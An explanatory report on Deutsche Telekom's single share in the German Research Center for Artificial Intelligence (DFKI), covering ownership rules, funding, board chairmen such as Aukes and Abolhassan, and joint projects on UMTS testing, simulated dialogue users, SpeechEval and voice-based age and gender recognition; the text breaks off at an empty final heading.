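# Deutsche Telekom as shareholder and research partner of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI)

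## What is DFKI, and what does a company get by owning a share in it?

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, or DFKI) is a non-profit research company founded in 1988. Its registered office is in Kaiserslautern, in south-west Germany. Its owners are three universities, the Fraunhofer society (a large German organisation for applied research) and a group of companies that includes Deutsche Telekom. Public bodies pay for most of its work. DFKI calls this arrangement a public-private partnership.

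Deutsche Telekom, based in Bonn, is Germany's largest telecommunications company and the successor to the telephone business of the old state post office. Besides its share in DFKI, it has its own research and development unit, T-Labs, which it founded in 2004 with the Technical University of Berlin and which was previously called Deutsche Telekom Laboratories and Telekom Innovation Laboratories. The share's value to Telekom depends on how DFKI works.

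### Origins and size

On 4 July 1988 the federal government, the states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland and the newly founded DFKI signed a framework contract, and the shareholders signed a consortium agreement among themselves. That November DFKI signed a further contract with the universities of Kaiserslautern and Saarland on joint research, overlapping staff and the use of each other's facilities. The dates come from DFKI's audited accounts for 2021, *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), where DFKI describes its task as taking up the research interests of industry and carrying university results into applied research and business.

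DFKI has the legal form of an ordinary German limited company (GmbH), but the purpose clause in its articles of association binds it to exclusively charitable aims. The tax office in Kaiserslautern first recognised its non-profit status in January 1990 and has confirmed it ever since, most recently (as of those accounts) in August 2021.

DFKI has since expanded well beyond its two founding universities. The Hannover Messe trade fair's profile of DFKI, *Intelligente Lösungen für die Wissensgesellschaft*, lists sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier. Its departments work in fields including language technology, robotics, computer vision and factory automation. In an undated self-description, written before the federal research ministry took its present name, DFKI reports about 930 researchers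 and administrators, 630 graduate students and more than 560 projects. At the end of 2021, it had 818 employees and 571 student assistants.

DFKI's latest annual accounts, the *Jahresabschluss 2025*, show total output (revenue adjusted for the change in unfinished projects) of €93.8 million, slightly down from €96.2 million the year before. Staff cost €72.1 million. The surplus for the year was €47,576, after a loss of about €331,000 in 2024, so DFKI roughly breaks even.

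### How a company becomes an owner

Google's German subsidiary acquired one share in DFKI in October 2015 and became its 17th industrial shareholder, according to DFKI's *News 2/2015* (2015). It contributed capital and received a seat on the supervisory board, which oversees DFKI's management. DFKI publicized the event with a press conference in Saarbrücken and a video message from the federal research minister. Wieland Holfelder, an engineering director at Google Germany, said that Google had already worked closely with DFKI for years and wanted to deepen the partnership. He hoped that technical developments from the research would end up in Google's services. He was still Google's delegate on the board six years later.

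DFKI's share capital is €2.08 million, divided into 40 shares of €52,000 each. At the end of 2021, 33 outside owners held one share each, or 2.5 per cent, and DFKI held the other seven itself. It says it wants to pass these on to suitable companies. Each newcomer receives a single numbered share in a notarised transfer. DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2020 bis zum 31.12.2020* records four such transfers in one year: to Bilfinger, an industrial services group; Rosen, which inspects pipelines; NVIDIA, a chip designer; and Sartorius, a laboratory supplier. Each of the four had a delegate on the supervisory board within six months.

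DFKI does not state the price of a share in these accounts, but judging by its balance sheets, the shareholders who joined in 2020 and 2025 very probably paid the face value of €52,000 per share, unless DFKI booked a premium as ordinary income. In 2020 its equity grew by €4,863,048. The year's surplus accounts for €4,655,048 of that, and the remaining €208,000 is exactly four times €52,000. In 2025, when one more share left DFKI's own holding, equity rose by €52,000 more than the surplus. Google may have paid the same in 2015, but that is an inference from these later cases.

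If the guess is right, a share is cheap. All 33 outside shares together have a face value of €1.716 million, less than two per cent of DFKI's 2025 turnover. The owners' capital does not meaningfully finance the research.

The 2021 list of owners has 29 companies, the three universities (Kaiserslautern, Saarland and Bremen) and Fraunhofer. The companies include SAP, Bosch, BMW, Volkswagen, Airbus, Microsoft, Intel and Munich Re, the farm-machinery makers Claas and John Deere, and some much smaller firms, such as the Kaiserslautern software company Empolis. A company's size does not affect its stake. Several groups hold their share through a subsidiary. NVIDIA uses a company in the British Virgin Islands, and Telekom uses Deutsche Telekom Venture Funds GmbH.

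The group of shareholders has changed slightly since then. Outside owners still held €1.716 million of the capital at the end of 2022 and 2023, according to DFKI's *Jahresabschluss 2023*. One share went back to DFKI in 2024, and one passed to an outside owner in 2025. These figures don't identify the shareholders, so a company on the 2021 list may have left.

### What the share carries with it

A shareholder's most tangible right is to send one delegate to the supervisory board. The federal government and the states where DFKI has its seats may each send one too. Delegates are unpaid. In 2021 the board had 36 members: 32 from shareholders, one each from Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and one from the federal research ministry. Deutsche Börse, the stock-exchange operator, was the only shareholder without a delegate. It had been entitled to one since July 2018 but had told DFKI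 that it would not send anyone for the time being.

The board had 36 members and held two ordinary meetings in 2021, which makes it poorly suited to steering research. It does make real decisions. DFKI reports that the board approved the starting date of the new commercial managing director and was to decide in May 2022 whether the laboratory in Lower Saxony would become a permanent site. But a single company holds only one of the 36 seats, and a smaller executive committee meets separately.

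Owners also vote in the shareholders' meeting, where they adopt the accounts, choose the auditor and decide how to use the profit. Votes are allocated by share, so each outside owner has one vote. When DFKI put its 2021 accounts to a written vote in late 2022, 26 owners approved them, two abstained and five did not take part.

A share in DFKI differs most from a normal investment in how profit is treated. Because DFKI is a charitable company, German tax law forbids it to distribute profits to its shareholders, and a shareholder who leaves can take out no more than it put in. In line with this rule, the owners voted to move the entire €1,836,045 available for 2021 into reserves. Equity had by then grown to €29.4 million, fourteen times the share capital, but no owner can ever withdraw its part of the difference, so the €52,000 stake brings no financial return.

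It is fairly clear that shareholders get no preferential access to the results of DFKI's publicly funded research. DFKI declares in its accounts that it passes on these results without discrimination, as European rules on state aid for research require. Its stated purpose is to pass on knowledge to interested companies, research institutions and individuals, with no mention of shareholders. A newer version of the purpose clause, reproduced by the company-data service Implisense in *Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz GmbH*, lists the general public first.

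DFKI states that it supplied paid work to its shareholders on the terms it would give to unrelated parties, which rules out a shareholder discount, at least on paper. The accounts do not show who keeps the patents. The articles of association or an individual research contract could give a shareholder a preferential right to inventions or an option on licences. Proving that Telekom or Google has bought privileged access to DFKI's patents would require one of those documents.

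### Where the money comes from

DFKI has to live from projects. It has no institutional base funding, the standing annual budget that many public research institutes receive whether or not they win any particular project. DFKI repeats this in its current entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), which dates from 17 June 2026 and covers the financial year 2025. There it ranks public grants first among its sources of income, followed by commercial activity, donations and everything else.

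The entry lists 22 grants, each as a range €10,000 wide. They total between €70.9 million and €71.1 million. The table uses the lower end of each range.

| Source of grants in 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 25.5 |
| Eight other federal ministries | 17.5 |
| Six federal states | 17.8 |
| European Commission | 8.6 |
| Six smaller funders | 1.5 |

The research ministry alone supplied more than a third. The grants equal about three quarters of the total output of €93.8 million, but this comparison is rough because the two figures use different accounting methods.

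The phrase "no base funding" needs a small qualification. The six state grants are formally project grants, but each supports AI research at the DFKI location in the state that pays. In October 2021, the federal research ministry and seven states signed a memorandum that offered the prospect of €11 million a year from the ministry and another €11 million from the states combined, provided DFKI passes regular evaluations. This funding isn't guaranteed, but it is considerably steadier than money from one-off competitions.

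DFKI gives no amount for commercial activity in the register. Its published breakdown for 2021 shows €7.5 million from industry, or 9.9 per cent of that year's order volume, down from 13.8 per cent in 2020. DFKI blamed the pandemic. The drop also made publicly funded research harder to finance, because many public grants reimburse only part of a project's cost and DFKI uses its margin on private contracts to cover the rest. In 2021 it also drew €8.8 million from its reserves for this purpose. The profits, which owners cannot take out, therefore go largely towards publicly funded research.

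### Four ways for a company to be involved

A company can own a share in DFKI, commission research from it, join a publicly funded consortium with it or donate money to it. These arrangements involve different sums and rights, and the last three don't require a share, but press releases tend to call them all "partnerships".

A company that commissions work from DFKI sets the task and pays for it under a contract. DFKI does such work for its shareholders and, by its own account, for numerous industrial firms that are not shareholders. It separates contract research, which counts as part of its charitable purpose, from taxable business, such as building a special product function for a client or applying established knowledge. In 2021 contract research brought in €5.8 million (some of it from EU contracts) and taxable business €5.2 million. It is hard to tell how much of this came from shareholders.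 At the end of 2025 they owed DFKI about €0.5 million in unpaid bills, while other customers owed €7.3 million. This suggests that shareholders are not its main clients, but a balance on one day is weak evidence for a whole year's trade.

In a consortium, several organisations share work that the state funds, usually in part. A typical example is PROWILAN, which began in 2015 and aimed at a faster, more reliable wireless network for factories. The research ministry contributed €4.6 million, DFKI coordinated the project, and the other seven members included Bosch, ABB and the chipmaker NXP. ABB and NXP took part although, unlike Bosch, they are not on the 2021 list of DFKI's owners.

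Rosen cooperated with DFKI for more than seven years before it took a share in 2020. In DFKI's announcement, company representative Patrik Rosen described the purchase as the logical continuation of that work. Google gave a similar account in 2015. Because both companies worked with DFKI before they became shareholders, joint projects between DFKI and an owner can't simply be attributed to the ownership.

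Donations are the smallest item, at between €350,001 and €360,000 in 2025. Nearly all of that money came from Intel, for basic research in AI. Intel was also on the 2021 list of owners, and its 2025 donation was more than six times the face value of a share.

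## How long has Telekom been a shareholder, and how much say has it had?

Telekom has owned a share in DFKI since at least November 2006. The earliest evidence is DFKI's *Newsletter 2/2006*, which lists Deutsche Telekom AG as an industrial shareholder alongside DaimlerChrysler, Bertelsmann, Microsoft's German subsidiary and the software company IDS Scheer. The exact date is unknown because no announcement of the purchase has been found, although DFKI issued press releases when other companies joined.

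Telekom probably joined after March 2004. When Alcatel SEL, a Stuttgart maker of telecommunications equipment, bought a share in May 1998, DFKI (1998) named Siemens, Daimler-Benz and SAP as fellow owners. DFKI's *Newsletter 1 / 2004* (2004) lists DaimlerChrysler, SAP, IDS Scheer and Dresdner Bank. Telekom is on neither list, but that alone proves little, because both lists are explicitly partial and Alcatel SEL is also missing from the second.

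The 2004 omission is stronger evidence because the same issue gave a double-page spread to DFKI's joint projects with Telekom and announced Telekom's Chief Innovation Officer, Hans-Albert Aukes, as the main speaker at a conference on language technology. If Telekom had been an owner, this was an obvious place to mention it. Another was in February 2006, when DFKI, Telekom and the state of Saarland celebrated five years of a joint multimedia programme. DFKI's press release *Multimediainitiative seit fünf Jahren erfolgreich* (2006) mentions Telekom only as a partner. If Telekom was left out both times because it was not yet a shareholder, it joined between February and November 2006. This is a guess, and it could have joined much earlier.

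Telekom's cooperation with DFKI predates any documented shareholding. Telekom and Saarland signed the contract for the multimedia programme in 2001, and DFKI ran two of the programme's projects. If Telekom did become a shareholder in 2006, it worked with DFKI before taking a share, as Google and Rosen did.

The size of Telekom's stake is certain only for recent years. At the end of 2021 it was the usual single share of 2.5 per cent, but no published source gives the figure for 2006. Telekom's venture-fund subsidiary held the share in 2021, and it is unclear whether it was the original buyer or took the share over later. DFKI's public lists name the parent company throughout, but DFKI uses the names of parents and subsidiaries loosely, so the lists don't show which of the two held the share.

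### Whom did Hans-Albert Aukes represent?

Aukes, the innovation chief from the 2004 conference programme, later chaired DFKI's supervisory board for thirteen years, from 2006 until 7 November 2019. The evidence doesn't support counting all of those years as Telekom influence. Counting them all, along with the term of Ferri Abolhassan, a later chairman from Telekom, would give the company sixteen of the nineteen years up to 2025.

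The company profile in DFKI's *News 2_2019* (2019), from Aukes's last year as chairman, lists him with "BMBF", then the abbreviation for the federal research ministry. It lists his deputy with her Saarland government post, so "BMBF" very probably shows who had sent him. Since the ministry has its own seat, Telekom was free to send a separate delegate in 2019, and Aukes was most likely not that delegate.

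It is harder to say whom Aukes represented at the start. The business directory Zonebourse, a weak source, lists his Telekom post as a former one and gives no end date. It also lists him as a principal of KIBG (Künstliche Intelligenz Beteiligungen GmbH) since July 2011. KIBG is a holding company that owns a share in DFKI, so Aukes had a third possible route onto the board. KIBG looks closer to DFKI than to Telekom, since its current delegate, Reinhard Karger, was DFKI's spokesman as late as 2022.

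Aukes may have joined the board in 2006 as Telekom's delegate and later switched to representing the ministry, or he may have represented the ministry all along. A board list from his first few years would settle this. Without one, the early part of his term counts as possible Telekom representation, and the end of it doesn't count. He presumably still knew Telekom well and had contacts there, but a former employee's contacts give a company much less influence than a delegate does.

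When Aukes left, the board made him a DFKI Fellow, DFKI's highest award. DFKI (2019) reported that its financial volume had grown under his chairmanship from €14.1 million in 2006 to €48.9 million in 2018. But at the time, DFKI had reported more than €21 million for 2006, so it grew by a factor of about 3.5 or 2.3, depending on which figure is right. This growth is poor evidence of what a chairman from industry contributed, because public bodies pay for most of DFKI's work.

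### Ferri Abolhassan's term

Aukes's successor, Gabriël Clemens, had no connection to Telekom. He came from VSE, a Saarland energy company that had been a shareholder since 2013, and served one three-year term.

Abolhassan joined the board as Telekom's delegate on 9 July 2021, and the members elected him chairman at their meeting in Bremen on 3 November 2022. He is the only chairman who was clearly a Telekom delegate. At the time he ran the company's German customer service, with around 33,000 employees, and was also responsible for its shops, jobs that had little to do with research.

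Abolhassan had personal ties to DFKI's surroundings long before his election. He was born in Saarbrücken and took his doctorate in computer science at Saarland University. From 2001 to 2005 he was co-chief executive of IDS Scheer, then one of DFKI's owners. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, who also studied computer science in Saarbrücken, said on the day of the election that he knew and valued Abolhassan as a scientist and manager. The board may well have chosen Abolhassan as much for this background as for his employer.

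His connection to Telekom's business became closer during the term. On 13 October 2023 Telekom's supervisory board appointed him to its management board as head of T-Systems, Telekom's subsidiary for business IT services, from 1 January 2024. T-Systems (2023) mentioned the DFKI chairmanship in his biography, near the end of a long list of posts. He therefore ran T-Systems for the last 22 months of his term as DFKI's chairman, while DFKI was trying to sharpen what it offers to German industry. The two interests overlap, and a chairman in that position could learn useful things early. There is no public evidence that he steered work towards T-Systems or that DFKI gave it better terms than others.

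When Abolhassan took office, DFKI (2022) reported that he saw it as his responsibility to support initiatives that bring research results into industry even faster. This largely continued DFKI's existing course. DFKI had run transfer centres for commercial applications since at least 2004, and under Clemens the board had worked out a concept for new ones. A chairman from almost any other industrial shareholder would probably have said the same.

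At the end of Abolhassan's term, DFKI (2025) credited his chairmanship with further expanding its transfer business. Krüger thanked him for promoting DFKI's "transfer spirit" and called him an important adviser and an "energetic sparring partner". This was farewell praise, and DFKI gave no figure for the expansion and named no project or contract that he had brought about. It had published a growth figure for both of his predecessors. Under Clemens, the financial volume rose 46 per cent, from €56.6 million in 2019 to an estimated €82.8 million in 2022. DFKI's total output in 2025 was €93.8 million, which would mean growth of about 13 per cent under Abolhassan if the two measures are comparable. Public grants drive the total, however, so it is not a good measure of his performance. Testing the claim about transfer would require DFKI's income from industry for 2022 to 2025.

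Abolhassan was elected chairman of DFKI's supervisory board for a fixed term. DIGITAL X's *Dr. Ferri Abolhassan*, a speaker biography for a Telekom business event in 2025, calls him an "honorary chairman", which in English suggests a ceremonial title. The phrase is probably a poor translation of the German *ehrenamtlich*, which describes an office held without pay. DFKI's delegates are unpaid, and the T-Systems biography uses a similar phrase, "on a voluntary basis", for his work as an ambassador for Saarland. This is an inference, because the German original of the event page has not been found.

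Abolhassan's term ended on 3 November 2025. He did not stand again, and neither did his deputy, Elena Yorgova-Ramanauskas of the Saarland economics ministry. On 20 November the board elected Oscar-Werner Reif, chief technology officer of Sartorius, as the new chairman, with Lutz Rumkorf of the Rhineland-Palatinate science ministry as his deputy. DFKI gave no reason for Abolhassan's decision. Clemens had also left after one term, and Abolhassan kept his ordinary seat, so the decision should not be read as a retreat by Telekom.

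### One seat among 38

Telekom's formal weight on the board is now small. In August 2026, DFKI listed 38 members:

| Delegated by | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | 27 |
| State governments | 5 |
| Universities | 4 |
| Federal research ministry | 1 |
| Fraunhofer society | 1 |

Abolhassan is Telekom's only delegate. The much smaller Empolis also has one, and direct competitors of T-Systems in business IT, such as Accenture, are also represented. The companies would have a clear majority if they voted together, but they come from industries as different as reinsurance and farm machinery, and it is hard to see what research agenda they would all share.

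Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, is a second personal link between the two organisations. Telekom has appointed him to its supervisory board, according to TelcoTitans' *DT’s staid board adds tech clout*, and he is also SAP's delegate at DFKI. He can carry knowledge between the two boards, within the limits of confidentiality, but he represents SAP at DFKI, so Telekom does not gain a second seat there.

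The supervisory board's powers matter more than the head count. In a German limited company, the articles of association largely settle which decisions need the board's consent. In practice, DFKI's board has dealt with the organisation as a whole. During Clemens's term it discussed the research ministry's evaluation of DFKI and a strategy for the future of AI, and in the same years DFKI opened a branch office in Lübeck and a laboratory in Darmstadt. Such decisions affect research over the long run, because a new laboratory brings new professors and subjects, and a strategy paper can help one field grow faster than another.

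The board has much less say over individual projects. The public funders choose which ones to support. DFKI said in 2019 that a scientific advisory board of international experts audits the progress and results of the state-funded projects twice a year, and that the research ministry regularly evaluates DFKI as a whole. A Telekom delegate could suggest at a meeting that DFKI study, say, fault detection in telephone networks, but could not order the work and would still have to find someone to pay for it.

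A chairman has more influence than his single vote gives him, mainly because he talks to the management between meetings. Krüger thanked Clemens for his contributions at "numerous preparatory meetings" and described Abolhassan as an adviser. The board also has a smaller executive committee. Reif joined it in November 2022 and Rumkorf had been a member since 2017, so both had years of closer involvement before they took over. It is unclear whether Telekom still has a place on this committee. From 2022 to 2025, Telekom's delegate had regular access to DFKI's chief executive and a real chance to shape its priorities. Whether he changed any particular decision is unknown, and only board minutes or the recollections of those present could show it.

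Sartorius had DFKI working on its problems before it had a seat on the board. In 2019 it set up the Sartorius AI Lab, a joint laboratory at DFKI in Kaiserslautern, to develop AI methods for the life sciences, and it uses the results to improve its products. It bought its share in DFKI in 2020, and its chief technology officer became chairman only in 2025.

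## What research have Telekom and DFKI done together?

Between 2002 and 2010, Telekom and DFKI worked together mostly on mobile internet services and on computers that talk to people over the telephone. The table lists five projects and stops in 2010, but the cooperation may have continued after that. This report leaves open whether the two have since done joint research on 6G networks, German language models or AI computing centres.

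| Project | Years | Partners besides Telekom and DFKI | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doit | from 2002 | Saarland economics ministry | Telekom and Saarland, €1.6 million |
| SmartWeb | 2004–2007 | 13 companies, institutes and universities | Federal research ministry, €13.7 million |
| MeMo | 2006–2008 | DAI-Labor at the Technical University (TU) of Berlin | T-Labs |
| Speaker age and gender | papers 2007–2010 | Siemens, Sympalog | Telekom and Siemens (2007 comparison) |
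| SpeechEval | about 2009–2010 | TU Berlin | European Regional Development Fund |

None of the five projects involved only Telekom and DFKI. MeMo and SpeechEval came closest, because T-Labs was an affiliated institute of TU Berlin. SmartWeb was an ordinary public consortium.

### A test network in Saarbrücken

Telekom and the Saarland government signed the contracts on 22 August 2002 for Doit, a centre at DFKI in Saarbrücken where companies could try out applications for UMTS, the third generation of mobile networks. According to DFKI's *UMTS-„Doit“*, the two funders paid €1.6 million between them. T-Mobile Germany supplied the network equipment, and DFKI ran the project jointly with T-Systems Nova, another Telekom company.

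The plan was to build a complete UMTS network on site so that a company could test its service over the whole connection. DFKI expected data rates of 384 kilobits a second, or up to 2 megabits under special conditions, and advertised this as up to thirty times faster than ISDN, the digital telephone line of the time. Only the higher rate supports that claim, since 384 kilobits a second is about six times the speed of a single ISDN channel.

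Small firms could show a product to prospective users without a large investment, and DFKI staff advised them on planning and business models. One suggested application was an electronic shopping list that reminded its owner to buy an item when a shop selling it was nearby.

Doit was closer to a service for launching UMTS than to a research project. DFKI's *UMTS-DoiT* lists its goals as introducing UMTS in line with the market, getting mobile broadband services on sale quickly, and making UMTS an attraction of the Saarland region. DFKI also had a research interest in the centre. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI, argued that the new phones had too many functions for menus and keypads, and that speech and gesture would have to replace them. DFKI's *UMTS-Test- und Demonstrationszentrum "Doit"* (2002) invited the press to a presentation by Wahlster, the Saarland economics minister and Josef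 Brauner of Telekom's management board, so Telekom treated the centre as a matter for its top management.

There is little evidence of results. DFKI showed broadband applications from Doit on Saarland University's stand at the CeBIT computer fair in 2004. In 2006 the partners reviewed the multimedia programme that included Doit. DFKI reported that Telekom and Saarland had each committed €1.25 million to the programme over five years. If all of Doit's money came from the programme, it took up nearly two thirds of that budget. DFKI also ran the programme's Saarland Unwired project. Bernhard Bresonik of T-Systems said that developers had produced many concepts and prototypes on the UMTS network and that these had strongly boosted the marketing of mobile broadband services. DFKI's summary of the review event doesn't give the number of concepts and prototypes or name any Doit application that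 went on sale.

### SmartWeb and the date of Telekom's share

Wahlster pursued speech and gesture on a much larger scale in SmartWeb, which DFKI led from 2004 to 2007. The project was meant to let people ask a mobile device a question in ordinary language and get an answer from the web, or complete a task such as buying a ticket.

Programs cannot easily extract facts from most web pages, because the text is written for human readers. SmartWeb therefore drew on the semantic web, which consists of pages with machine-readable labels. Such pages were rare because labelling them by hand was slow and expensive, so the partners used language technology to label ordinary pages automatically. One planned demonstrator was a personal guide to the 2006 football World Cup. In another, a car that detected aquaplaning sent a warning to a motorcycle behind it. The system combined up to five kinds of input,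 which Wahlster listed in a slide presentation as speech, camera images, pen gestures, touch and signals from the user's body.

Deutsche Telekom took part in the SmartWeb project. DFKI's *SmartWeb* lists it, with T-Systems Nova, among fifteen partners that also include BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Siemens and five universities. Telekom's task and its share of the €13.7 million in federal funding are unclear. Wahlster's slides also mention a Telekom World Cup service called "WM-Fankurve", but this doesn't establish that the service used SmartWeb technology.

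A company very probably did not need to own a share of DFKI to join SmartWeb. When Microsoft became a shareholder in October 2005, DFKI's *Newsletter 2_2005* (2005) listed it alongside DaimlerChrysler, SAP, Telekom, Bertelsmann, IDS Scheer and blue order. BMW, Siemens and the small software firms Ontoprise and Sympalog were all in SmartWeb but not on that list. The list may be incomplete, since Siemens had been an owner in 1998, but DFKI is very unlikely to have left out all four.

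The same list shows that Telekom was already an owner in autumn 2005, so it did not buy its share in 2006. It may have bought it between March 2004 and autumn 2005, around the time it was setting up T-Labs, but that is a guess.

### Simulating the confused customer

Telekom named DFKI as its partner for user interfaces when it opened the T-Labs building in Berlin in 2005. The announcement described a future in which customers would hold a natural dialogue with Telekom's devices and services, using voice and gesture, but gave no project, budget or duration for the work with DFKI. Over the next five years, researchers from both organisations published several papers on spoken dialogue, which very likely came from this cooperation.

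T-Labs funded an early project called MeMo, short for "mental models", from July 2006 to June 2008. Companies that ran automated telephone services had to recruit people to test them, which was slow and costly. In the paper *MeMo*, Möller, Englert and colleagues proposed replacing many of these people with simulated users that made realistic mistakes. Five of the paper's eight authors worked at T-Labs, two at DFKI and one at DAI-Labor, a TU Berlin laboratory.

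To find out what mistakes people make, they studied transcripts of 24 users talking to a system that controlled lamps, blinds, televisions and other household devices. Many errors were simple, such as staying silent or using a word the system could not process. But 20 to 40 per cent came from a wrong idea of how the system worked. A user might give a command that was valid only at another point in the dialogue, ask the system to dim a lamp that could only be switched on or off, or refer to a device by its position when the system had no record of positions.

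The MeMo workbench needed a description of the tasks and dialogue steps that the system allowed, and a matching description of what users wanted and expected. A simulated user then worked through a task, sometimes leaving the correct path in one of the ways above. The software logged each mismatch, weighted it by how much it delayed the dialogue, and predicted how real users would rate the system. The team planned to try this on the household system and on SmartWeb's question-answering system, so work that Telekom paid for drew directly on DFKI's public project.

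*MeMo Workbench for Semi-Automated Usability Testing* (Engelbrecht, Kruppa and colleagues, 2008) presented first results on the workbench's reliability. A later evaluation without a DFKI author, *Analysis of a New Simulation Approach to Dialog System Evaluation* (Engelbrecht, Quade and Möller), found that the simulated dialogues resembled real ones less closely than two sets of real dialogues resembled each other. However, the simulation predicted differences between system versions and between user groups quite well in relative terms. This makes it useful for choosing between two designs, but much less useful for judging whether a design is good enough to launch.

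### Guessing a caller's age

The best-documented joint experiment tested whether a computer could tell a caller's age and sex from the voice alone. Telekom was developing a telephone service that would adapt to the caller, for instance by changing the hold music, the advertisements or the order of the menu. Metze, Ajmera and colleagues (2007) compared four systems in *Comparison of Four Approaches to Age and Gender Recognition for Telephone Applications*. The researchers came from T-Labs, T-Systems, DFKI, Siemens and Sympalog, and Telekom and Siemens funded the work.

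The systems had to sort speakers into seven groups: children up to 13, and males and females separately for young people (14–19), adults (20–64) and seniors (65 and over). The recordings came from a collection of 4,000 native German speakers reading numbers, words and sentences over the telephone. For most groups, the organisers chose 80 speakers for training and 20 for testing, but they had too few children and seniors to reach those numbers. One site prepared the data and did not compete. The others had a month to build a system with the training data, then received the test recordings and returned their answers a week later.

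The four systems listened for different things:

- System A ran seven speech-sound recognisers side by side, each trained on one group. The recogniser that fitted the recording best decided the answer.
- System B computed 17 measures of the voice, including its pitch and tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness. Three small neural networks judged the sex, the age if female and the age if male, and a probabilistic model combined their verdicts.
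- System C measured how far the peaks of the voice's spectrum departed from a smoothed version of it. High voices tend to depart further.
- System D modelled the typical short-term sound spectrum of each group, with a separate model for sex.

| Percentage correct | All recordings | Long sentences | Short utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 54 | 61 | 45 |
| System B | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| System C | 27 | 31 | 23 |
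| System D | 42 | 45 | 38 |
| Human listeners | 55 | 60 | 51 |

Random guessing among seven groups would be right about 14 per cent of the time, so System A did well. On average it matched people, but it did worse than them on short utterances, probably because it relied on sequences of sounds and a short utterance contains few. System C was at a disadvantage because its developers could not separate young people from adults, so they merged the two groups and gave up on identifying the young. Metze and colleagues did not state which laboratory built which system, but System C used a method that Jitendra Ajmera of T-Labs had published the year before, so this system, the weakest, probably came from T-Labs. A majority vote among the other three did worse than System A alone.

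The comparison with people needs some caution. The listeners were 30 members of the research teams, not the public. Each reportedly heard 100 recordings, which would make 3,000 judgements, but the published results include 4,772. This discrepancy doesn't change the main finding that age is hard to hear, even for people who study speech. A service that judged age by voice would be wrong about nearly half its callers. However, most mistakes were between neighbouring age groups, and playing the wrong waiting music does little harm.

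Christian Müller of DFKI and Felix Burkhardt of T-Systems kept working on the problem in *Combining short-term cepstral and long-term pitch features* (2007), which compared three new systems. The best one combined a model of the short-term spectrum with measurements of pitch over a longer stretch of speech.

Three years later they applied the idea to cars, where a system might enlarge the display text for an older driver. In *Automatic Speaker Age and Gender Recognition in the Car*, Feld, Burkhardt and Müller used 47 hours of telephone speech from 954 Germans. They adjusted a general statistical model to fit each speaker's voice, turned the result into a long list of numbers, and trained a classifier for each age and gender group to separate its members from everyone else. After tuning, the system was right about 43 per cent of the time on the development recordings. It reached 38 per cent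 in a single attempt on recordings the researchers had not seen.

This lower figure is not comparable with the 54 per cent of 2007, because the age boundaries were different (senior now meant over 54) and a typical utterance lasted only about two seconds. Feld and colleagues tested telephone recordings, not speech recorded in a moving car, so their result is weak evidence of how well the idea would work on the road.

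### A machine that calls other machines

SpeechEval addressed the same problem as MeMo, but it tested a system by telephoning it and talking to it. This removed one of MeMo's main drawbacks, the need to describe the system in a formal model first, which took work and simplified the real system.

*SpeechEval* (Scheffler, Roller and Reithinger, 2009) describes DFKI's part of the design. Software recognises what the system under test has said, works out whether it is a question, an instruction or something else, and chooses a reply, which a synthetic voice speaks over the phone. It bases this choice on what real callers did in similar situations. If a situation is new, the software compares its features, such as the number of errors so far and whether the caller is a novice, with those of known situations.

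The real callers came from the VOICE Awards, an annual contest for commercial German telephone systems. Ten lay people called each system in each year of the contest. DFKI was assembling a collection of about 1,900 dialogues with 130 systems, covering tasks from banking to cinema tickets, and had transcribed roughly half of it. Most of the callers' turns were a single word, which made them easier to imitate convincingly.

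DFKI also used the collection to teach the program the vocabulary of each field. A statistical test picked out words that were unusually common in one kind of dialogue. From only 58 banking dialogues, it ranked "Kontostand" (account balance) and "Kontonummer" (account number) highest. It also picked out "möchten" (would like), which is common in customer service generally.

*Usability Engineering for Spoken Dialogue Systems via Statistical User Models*, a joint paper with T-Labs by Möller, Schleicher and colleagues, covers the scoring. It treats the caller's satisfaction as a hidden state from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) that can change at every turn. The program calculates the most likely course of that satisfaction from observable signs that tend to go with it, such as long delays and error messages. To train the model, the researchers asked people to rate a prototype each time it spoke.

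Deutsche Telekom's *"I did not understand you" was yesterday* describes the result as a process for testing speech systems automatically, developed over two and a half years. DFKI reports that it validated the approach on commercial telephone systems without access to their inner workings. A successful call would show that the simulated caller can cope with an unfamiliar system. It is harder to establish whether the simulated caller's satisfaction scores agree with those of real customers, and the researchers were still working on this when they wrote the joint paper.

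SpeechEval also led to a joint patent application, which Telekom, DFKI and TU Berlin filed at the European Patent Office in July 2010. *Automatisiertes Auswerten der Nutzbarkeit eines Sprachdialogsystems* (Schleicher, Reithinger and colleagues, 2011) lists eight inventors, the same eight people who wrote the joint paper. In at least this case, the partners applied as co-owners, though the application does not prove that a patent was granted. Telekom's own researchers had helped to invent the system, and TU Berlin, which is not on the 2021 list of DFKI's owners, had the same standing in the application, so Telekom's part in it does not indicate a shareholder's privilege.

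### From T-Labs to DFKI

Sebastian Möller, an author of both the MeMo and the SpeechEval papers, worked at T-Labs from 2005 to 2015, according to DFKI's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Sebastian Möller*. In April 2007 he became professor of quality and usability at TU Berlin, probably in the usability chair that Telekom had promised to endow when T-Labs opened. He has headed DFKI's research department for speech and language technology since 2017 and kept his professorship when he took over.

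By then he had known DFKI's speech researchers for more than ten years, and the joint projects must have made the move easier. The projects don't fully explain the move, because he had left T-Labs two years earlier and was vice dean of his faculty in between. Roland Roller, who worked on SpeechEval at DFKI, was still publishing with him on biomedical language processing in 2024.

In this case, expertise moved from Telekom's laboratory to DFKI. T-Labs now describes its main fields as 6G, quantum technology and networks with built-in AI, while Möller's department at DFKI still works on speech, language and usability.

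## Did the tie give Telekom better access to AI research and a name for trustworthy AI?

The share has probably given Telekom some extra access to DFKI, mostly while Telekom's delegate chaired the board, but the company gets most of its outside research elsewhere. There is no sign that DFKI helped write Telekom's AI ethics guidelines. Telekom uses the DFKI name mainly to describe one of its executives.

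### What Telekom can learn from its seat

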